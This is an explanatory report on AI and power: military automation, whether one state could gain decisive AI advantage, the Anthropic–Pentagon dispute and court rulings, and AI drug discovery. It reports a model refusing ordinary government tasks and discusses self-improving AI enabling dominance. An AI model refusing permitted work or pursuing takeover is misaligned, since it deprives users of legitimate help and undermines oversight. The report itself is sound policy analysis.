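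The plan shows that automation has become important enough to reorganise the world's most expensive military around it, but not that machines run wars by themselves. CSIS found no system in Ukraine that could find, choose and attack a target on its own. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since said that one of the most common uses of its models is in drones that enter an assigned area, detect a target and act according to the mission's rules. It is unclear how much a human still decides in those missions.

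The military analyst Ryan points out in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia formed their own drone services before the American announcement. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, is therefore following two poorer armies in how it organises drone warfare. A country that leads in inventing a technology can still lag in using it well.

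### Could one state pull permanently ahead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The leader could then design weapons that destroyed a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, without heavy losses of its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a further step, in which the leader uses its advantage to keep rivals from ever catching up.

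This argument requires a sudden jump in military capability, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out, but it does not depend on Maven or on drone footage. If AI instead spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably stay close to military parity.

Better software does not immediately produce more weapons, which is one reason to doubt that the advantage would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a leader could build them. However, a superhuman system might invent a new kind of weapon, or find a much better strategy, that made numbers less important. Nobody can rule this out, but it is speculative.

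In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding expect large first-mover advantages to be harder to sustain when military AI builds directly on open civilian research. Their examples are image recognition for reconnaissance and predictions for logistics, both of which Maven does. Their argument is weaker for the newest frontier models, because companies now keep much of the research behind them secret.

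Organisations also adopt new methods slowly. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an army must reorganise to use it. A $75 guidance module is cheap and requires little reorganisation, so it should spread quickly. A system like Maven costs far more and changes how headquarters work, so it should spread slowly and benefit those who master it early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the example of tanks, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany used more systematically in the Second. Slow adoption can therefore delay a leader that wants to exploit its lead as well as rivals that want to copy it.

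Cheap drones do not spread power evenly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that many states depend on Chinese manufacturers for key parts. Any army can buy a guidance module in peacetime, but China could cut off supplies in a war. In that case, an early lead in manufacturing might matter more than an early lead in AI.

Rivals might also steal the leading model. *Against racing to AGI* cites security research finding that current defences cannot prevent theft by states. Theft is most effective when the lead consists of a single model. A thief would still need the chips to run it, and would not get the fresh data and trained staff needed to keep improving a weapon.

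A rival that expects to lose might strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt at AI dominance. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. This works only if states can see a breakthrough coming, find the right data centres and act in time. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to win might also start a war. If the threat worked, it would stop one state from dominating the others, but AI could still concentrate power within each state.

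### The nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. No rival could defend against these weapons, yet the United States did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. During those four years, the Soviet government rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

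Part of the reason was that the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, three years after its first test, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb programme, also helped the Soviet Union catch up by giving it the programme's secrets, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. The United States misjudged how long its lead would last, too. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

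This is a single case. The United States never used its bombs to stop the Soviet programme, so the case does not show what a more ruthless government could have done. AI also differs from atomic bombs in an important way, because it can help to design its successors.

A short lead could also matter more if AI sped up technological progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century of progress compressed into a decade. At that pace, four years of progress would take about five months, so a state with a five-month lead could be as far ahead as the United States was in 1945, four years before its nuclear monopoly ended. But progress would be slower wherever it depended on expensive or slow experiments, and the leader would still have to manufacture its new weapons before a rival stole the designs or attacked the factories. A forecast of permanent military dominance therefore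 needs an estimate of how fast those factories could work, which can't be inferred from a lead on AI benchmarks.

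## Who decides how military AI is used, the supplier or the government?

In the United States, the government has mostly prevailed, because when one AI company refused its terms, others accepted them. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a national security risk, and two courts have disagreed on whether it acted legally. But the Pentagon never got unrestricted use of Claude. Armies outside the United States have far less control over their American suppliers.

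### How a contract dispute became a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded the two uses in dispute. The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

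That autumn, while discussing Claude's place on its general AI portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

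On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to military systems and the second treats it as essential to them.

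Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. On 2 March, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

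Losing the Pentagon as a customer would not have hurt Anthropic much; most of the pressure came from the government's influence over other companies. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Anthropic had a reason to make that estimate high, but more than a hundred business customers did contact it in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

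### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that a challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took everything else to Lin's court in California, and neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

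Lin ruled against the Pentagon on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

The Pentagon had warned in March that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. But the government never rebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, cannot see the military's prompts, and has no technical way to enforce its terms. The government then instead cited the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could try this, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

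Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Under the test she applied, a company has to show three things:

1. It engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's action would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the action.

The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, but Lin concluded that it had not proved this. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk in his memo. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The government conceded that no law authorised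 Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one. The law at issue, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation under this law, whatever the developer's motive. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

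| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Serious | Harmless |
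| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the laws explains why one designation could be blocked while the other stayed in force, but not why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Both cases rest on the same events and much the same record, so at least one court is wrong about the motive.

The courts also focused on different stages. Lin considered the period after Anthropic delivers a model, when the company can no longer intervene, and Katsas considered the training beforehand. Katsas's concern is legitimate because a developer does shape a model before handing it over, but the evidence that Anthropic's training had ever hampered the military is weak. Katsas cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, but the refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial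 version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation. In what appears to be the same episode, Lin found that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude but done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that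 the full court would probably hear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote.

The ban remains in force for now, but it is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. According to Mondaq (2026), a contractor may have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work, but the order does not by itself stop the company from using Claude in unrelated business.

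### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government's best argument is that the people who make military policy should be accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not Amodei. If a company forbids a use of force that Congress permits, it is making military policy that nobody elected it to make. There is also a practical problem, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer a call. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

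Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Models are also hard to inspect. According to Huamani, government lawyers described them as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate one as it would hardware.

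These are good reasons for the government not to buy Claude, which it was always free to refuse, but poor reasons to call Anthropic a threat to national security. Every frontier model is opaque, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than the others. Despite the alleged danger, the Pentagon also insisted on keeping Claude for up to six months and used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

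Anthropic's best argument is that a company should be able to decline a use of its product, and explain why in public, without the government trying to ruin it. Otherwise, suppliers will keep quiet about dangers they understand better than anyone else. Trade associations told Lin that their members fear the same treatment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The National Law Review (2026) likewise argues that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its military needs.

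The case is harder when the Pentagon doesn't deal with a supplier directly, because it can stop buying Claude and still receive it inside another contractor's software. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in preventing this, and in practice the exclusion that survived in the D.C. Circuit does little more than that. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules already let the Pentagon prevent this indirect supply. If she is right, the government could have kept full control over how it fights without the designation, and certainly without telling every military contractor to boycott the company.

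Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because its refusal covers only its own models. If surveillance law is out of date, that refusal is a poor substitute for a new law.

### What rivals accepted, and how hard Claude was to replace

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Google and xAI all have models on the Pentagon's portal. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so these companies have presumably accepted "any lawful use" in any contract they have signed since. Toh and Mullins (2026) write more cautiously in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

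A company can accept that clause and still add safeguards of its own. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge, but his complaint suggests that OpenAI's deal included some technical limits. The most important issue in such a deal is who decides whether a use is lawful. If the government's lawyers decide, the supplier has given up the kind of refusal that Anthropic insisted on.

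Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such employee pressure may not last, since Google left Project Maven after its employees protested but now supplies the Pentagon again.

Replacing Claude took time after its removal was announced. Anthropic's models were the first frontier models on the military's classified networks, so other software had come to depend on them. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They report that the Pentagon relies more on OpenAI but has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems. The news reports they cite for this struggle are from March, only weeks after the ban, so they are weak evidence that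 it continued into the autumn.

On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. He said it was not using it for war, supply-chain activities or anything that Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses. Freedom Bunker also quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That appears to conflict with Anthropic's petition, in which the company says it agreed during negotiations to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

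Toh and Mullins see the military's use of Claude as one example of a much older dependence on private companies. In the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry made weapons, including prices and wages. From the 1980s, the government increasingly left development to private companies and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. After the Cold War, the defence industry merged into a handful of firms. The military now mostly rents its AI. For example, taxpayers funded the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

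### Foreign armies and American suppliers

A foreign army that uses American technology has to worry about both the supplier and the US government. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) collects statements made after Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, slowed down in Ukraine in October 2026. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the US government owns and controls Starshield, the company's service for government users, and that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on it. Trump replied, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon". On 24 October, as Ukraine reported that speeds had recovered, Musk said SpaceX had throttled Starlink there.

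These statements could both be true, because someone in the military could have ordered the limit without telling the president, and SpaceX could have carried it out. But nobody publicly accepted responsibility for the decision. Ukraine could not prevent an American company from slowing the connection, despite the bargaining power its battlefield data brings.

The episode worried Palantir's European customers. NATO bought Maven for its top military command in March 2025 and declared it fully capable in June 2026. Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's British and European business, told Reuters on 21 October that "there are no kill switches", and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn the system off remotely. He said customers can run it without Palantir's staff.

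Mosley has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. SpaceX has to supply a satellite connection continuously, so it can slow or stop the service at any time. Software that runs on a customer's own machines, however, keeps working without its maker, as Lin found with Claude.

An army can depend on its software supplier even if nobody can switch the software off. The supplier could withhold technical help and the updates that a targeting system needs to keep up with the enemy, and the US government could order an American company to do so. Germany and France have so far declined to adopt Maven for their own forces because they do not want to depend on an American supplier, and France has developed its own service. German Vice Admiral Thomas Daum also called it "out of the question" to give industry staff access to national datasets.

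### Few suppliers and one dominant buyer

How much the Pentagon loses by turning down a supplier depends on how good the best alternative is. Suppose Claude is worth 100 a year to the Pentagon, a rival's model is worth 95, and switching costs 20. If the Pentagon rejects Anthropic's terms, it loses 25 in the first year and 5 a year after that. If the best model from a willing supplier were worth only 40, it would lose 80 in the first year and 60 a year after that. These numbers are invented, but the first case is closer to the position in early 2026, when several companies had models of similar quality and others were willing to sell. Anthropic could therefore keep Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for them.

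A supplier has more influence when nobody else can match its product. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. White House officials were soon discussing how to work with the company, although the president had promised never to do business with it again. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. This was legal because Lin had suspended the ban by then, but officials would have had little reason to use Mythos if another company had offered an equally good model.

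The government also failed to break Anthropic financially. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September, but when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, CNBC put the company's valuation at almost $2 trillion. Lin's injunction, which blocked the wider boycott, must have helped. So must Anthropic's many civilian customers, which a company that sells mainly to the military would not have had.

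The government's complaint about unelected companies would be much stronger if every frontier developer refused the same use. The Pentagon would then have to accept the refusal, settle for a weaker model, build its own or force a company to comply, as Hegseth threatened. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with the data systems that models learn from. This would make the government less dependent on a few suppliers, but it would also leave fewer people outside government who could refuse it.

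## Who will control treatments discovered with AI?

The companies that pay for human trials will probably control treatments discovered with AI, and they often aren't the companies that build the AI. No AI-designed drug has yet won regulatory approval, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*, so the evidence comes from laboratories and unfinished trials. Patent law gives the inventor of a new drug a temporary monopoly, an advantage that first movers in news and warfare don't have. But testing a drug on people takes so long that rivals usually have years to catch up.

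### From biological target to sale

Drug research usually starts with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers design a molecule that acts on the target, test it in cells and animals, and then test it on people in three phases. AI helps most in the early steps.

| Step | What AI speeds up | Who usually owns the result | What could protect an early lead |
|---|---|---|---|
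| Finding a target | Searching genetic data, papers and patient records | Often nobody, since natural proteins are hard to patent | Secrecy until trials begin |
| Designing a molecule | Proposing shapes and predicting how well they bind | The company using the AI | Private models, then patents |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Choosing which molecules to make | The company paying for the tests | Private data, including failures |
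| Human trials | Little so far | The company running the trial | High cost and private human data |
| Approval | Preparing documents | The applicant | Periods in which copies are barred |
| Manufacture | Some fine-tuning of processes | The manufacturer | Factories and unpublished know-how |
| Sale | Little | The patent holder or its licensee | The patent, until it expires |

A drug can be called "AI-discovered" if AI helped with any of the early steps, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that the label has no agreed standard. The candidate closest to American approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered with physics simulations and machine learning. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought it for $4 billion, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda, rather than Nimbus, will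 therefore decide where to sell the pill and what to charge.

### What OpenAI's proteins do and don't do

In an experiment published in November 2026, OpenAI gave its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked it for minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on another molecule. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate protein shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

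OpenAI's research partner, Onava, tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Every target had at least one protein that bound to it, but 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A and only one to TrkA.

Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI* that a protein can bind to a target without changing the target's activity. One of the five targets was PD-L1, which some cancers use to evade the immune system, and a minibinder could bind to it without exposing the cancer. Researchers would still have to learn whether each protein avoids other molecules, stays stable, has a useful effect in the body and is safe.

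In a separate experiment, researchers redesigned antibodies that already bound to the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions showed binding. That starting point makes the 70% rate less impressive.

OpenAI has little exclusive control over AI protein design so far. RFdiffusion, a specialised model that anyone can download, had a higher hit rate in its original study than OpenAI's 11%, though both rates depend on how strictly each team filtered its candidates and what it counted as binding. Rival developers are also close. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* describes tests in which Anthropic's latest Claude models beat other language models and specialised models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins.

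The best evidence for a private lead comes from an internal OpenAI model that rivals can't use. On MotifBench, a computer test of protein design, 43.7% of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. A general model is also easier to direct than specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes switching between tasks just by changing the prompt. This would let more companies design proteins, but it would also make them more dependent on whoever controls access to the strongest biology models.

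### AlphaFold from open database to private engine

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is an example of a first mover gradually closing its technology. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published the code in July 2021 and opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later, the database held more than 200 million structures, which drug companies can use commercially.

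AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, a category that includes most pills. This makes it much more useful for designing drugs, and DeepMind restricted access to it. At first, researchers could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and no way to test most drug-like molecules. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code in November 2024, but gave the trained weights only to academics who applied for them, again for non-commercial use.

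Other groups copied AlphaFold 3 quickly. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, four months after the announcement. Researchers at MIT followed about two months later with Boltz-1, which companies can use freely. This suggests that restricting AlphaFold 3 gave Google a lead of about half a year.

AlphaFold's latest successor, IsoDDE, is fully private. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that Demis Hassabis founded in 2021 to use AlphaFold's methods to develop medicines, described the drug design engine in February 2026. In the hardest cases, those least like its training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller for more familiar structures.

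Isomorphic's results also suggest that open models caught up less fully than their release dates imply. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports that IsoDDE accurately predicted how antibodies attach to their targets 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3, and up to 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. If both comparisons used the same test, AlphaFold 3 was accurate more than eight times as often as Boltz-2 (19.8 / 2.3 ≈ 8.6). Isomorphic ran these tests itself and has an interest in showing a large gap. It published IsoDDE's scores but not the model, so rivals have less to copy than they had with AlphaFold 3.

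### Isomorphic has money but no human results

On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic raised $5 billion, the largest private funding round in biotechnology's history. It has raised at least $7.7 billion in total without disclosing a clinical programme, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. The company reports positive results in laboratory and animal tests for cancer and immune diseases but has published no data from them.

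Hassabis said in January that he expected the first human trials by the end of 2026. In November he had more than 20 programmes under way but would not repeat the date, and promised more news in 2027. He wants to build a platform that can produce hundreds of drugs a year. Sequoia, one of the new investors, is confident because Isomorphic's models improve predictably with more data and computing power. If that continues, a rich company could keep buying better predictions, though it would still have to find out whether they lead to better medicines.

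Isomorphic doesn't keep everything it designs. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million at the start of their collaboration and will pay up to $1.7 billion more if the work succeeds. Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have their own agreements with the company. A company with a secret model needs partners to run trials and sell drugs, at least until it can do both itself, and Isomorphic is raising money partly to build that ability.

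### How AI-designed drugs fare in people

Rentosertib, from Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about four years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests.

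In a 12-week trial, patients on the highest daily dose could forcefully exhale an average of 98.4 ml more air after a deep breath than at the start, while those on placebo exhaled 20.3 ml less, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The difference is about 119 ml, but the published margins of error imply a 95% range of roughly −11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain it. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

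The larger trial began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this trial if it goes well, which means late 2029 at the earliest. Insilico announced the molecule in early 2021. If it is approved on that schedule, about nine years of testing and review will have followed the 18 months of AI-assisted discovery.

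Zasocitinib is further along. Takeda has applied for approval with data from nearly 3,000 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* *AI in Drug Discovery* adds Recursion's REC-994, which had limited efficacy, and a programme that Exscientia stopped after seeing a competitor's data. Being first in AI drug design did not keep Exscientia independent. It put the first widely recognised AI-designed drug into human trials in 2020, and Recursion bought the company four years later.

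*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* puts the success rate of AI-discovered molecules at 80–90% in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and about 40% in phase 2, which tests whether the drug seems to work. AIAIAI.FYI puts the normal rates at about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2, and 25–30% in phase 3, a larger test of safety and benefit. If AI-discovered candidates pass phase 3 at the normal rate, about 9 in 100 would pass all three phases, compared with about 6 in 100 ordinary ones. A company that put 20 AI-discovered candidates into trials could then expect about two successes. The sample of AI-discovered molecules is small, so even this modest advantage is uncertain.

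No company dominates the trials either. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled candidates that had entered human trials, from 63 companies.

### How much time can AI save?

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives the average duration of each step of drug development. Suppose AI cuts the time discovery takes by four fifths and changes nothing else.

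| Step | Years now | Years with faster discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9.9 |

About 73% of the time remains. These figures are old, and trials now seem to take longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval for 2011–2020. With that figure, the total falls from 16 years to 12.4, and 78% remains.

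A cut of four fifths is also generous. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF*, published on Springer Nature Communities, says the company takes 13 months on average to choose a clinical candidate, while the industry takes two and a half to four years. That is a cut of 57–73%.

In the first example, a company with AI launches 3.6 years before a rival that starts on the same day without it. But the rival could instead wait for a copy of the AI. If one arrives after six months, as with AlphaFold 3, the rival then works just as fast and launches only six months behind.

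Faster discovery can shorten a first mover's lead if its rivals also have AI. Suppose a rival learns of a promising target only when the first company's drug enters human trials, and then designs its own molecule. Without AI, the rival launches 5.5 years after the first company because it has to repeat the discovery and laboratory work. If both companies have AI, the rival does that work faster and launches 1.9 years after the first.

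AI might also speed up trials, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that better drugs could cut them to a year. But Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main obstacle. Companies have to recruit patients at many hospitals and satisfy unclear regulations, and with many chronic diseases, it takes years to find out whether a treatment works. The trend so far supports her. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that development times grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, though AI-enabled programmes showed an early benefit.

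Teslo's argument also suggests how a lead could last. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she says that AI needs rich human data, especially from small early trials, before it can design good drugs. A company that runs many trials and keeps the results private could use them to choose better drug candidates for later trials. This data feedback loop would be slow, since each round of trials takes years.

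Trials can go much faster when governments want them to. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found that clinical development took a median of 7.3 years for infectious disease products, but only eight months for the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Governments paid for vaccines before they knew which would work, companies overlapped the trial phases, and the virus spread so fast that trials quickly showed who was protected. These three conditions rarely occur together for other diseases.

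### What a patent protects

A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. If a company files when it finishes designing a drug, the remaining steps in the example take nine years, leaving 11 years of protected sales. Each year cut from the trials would add a year of protected sales, but faster discovery would not add any. American law allows drug patents to be extended to make up for some of the time lost to testing and review, but an extended patent can last no more than 14 years after approval.

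Patents on AI-assisted drugs need a human inventor. American and British courts have rejected applications that named an AI system as the inventor, and in November 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to treat AI as a tool. A chemist who uses AI to arrive at a specific molecule can still qualify as the inventor, but a company that automated the whole process might have trouble naming anyone who conceived the drug. A competitor could challenge its patent on that ground.

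A leader also cannot easily patent everything its AI proposes. In 2023 the US Supreme Court struck down Amgen's patent claims on a whole class of antibodies defined by what they did, because Amgen had not taught others how to make the full range. AI could also help rivals design around narrower patents. GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences, differing at 44 positions, for the same new protein shape, and both showed signs of binding. A patent on one of these sequences and its close variants might not cover the other.

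### From owning a treatment to having power

The owner of a treatment with no substitute can charge a very high price. In 2016 England's drug-cost watchdog rejected Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug that Vertex listed at more than £100,000 per patient a year. Vertex turned down the health service's offer of about £500 million over five years, and most patients had to wait for the drug until the two sides reached a confidential agreement in October 2019. Vertex could hold out because no other company sold an equivalent, and the health service could hold out because it was the only large buyer in the country, which left patients with the least power.

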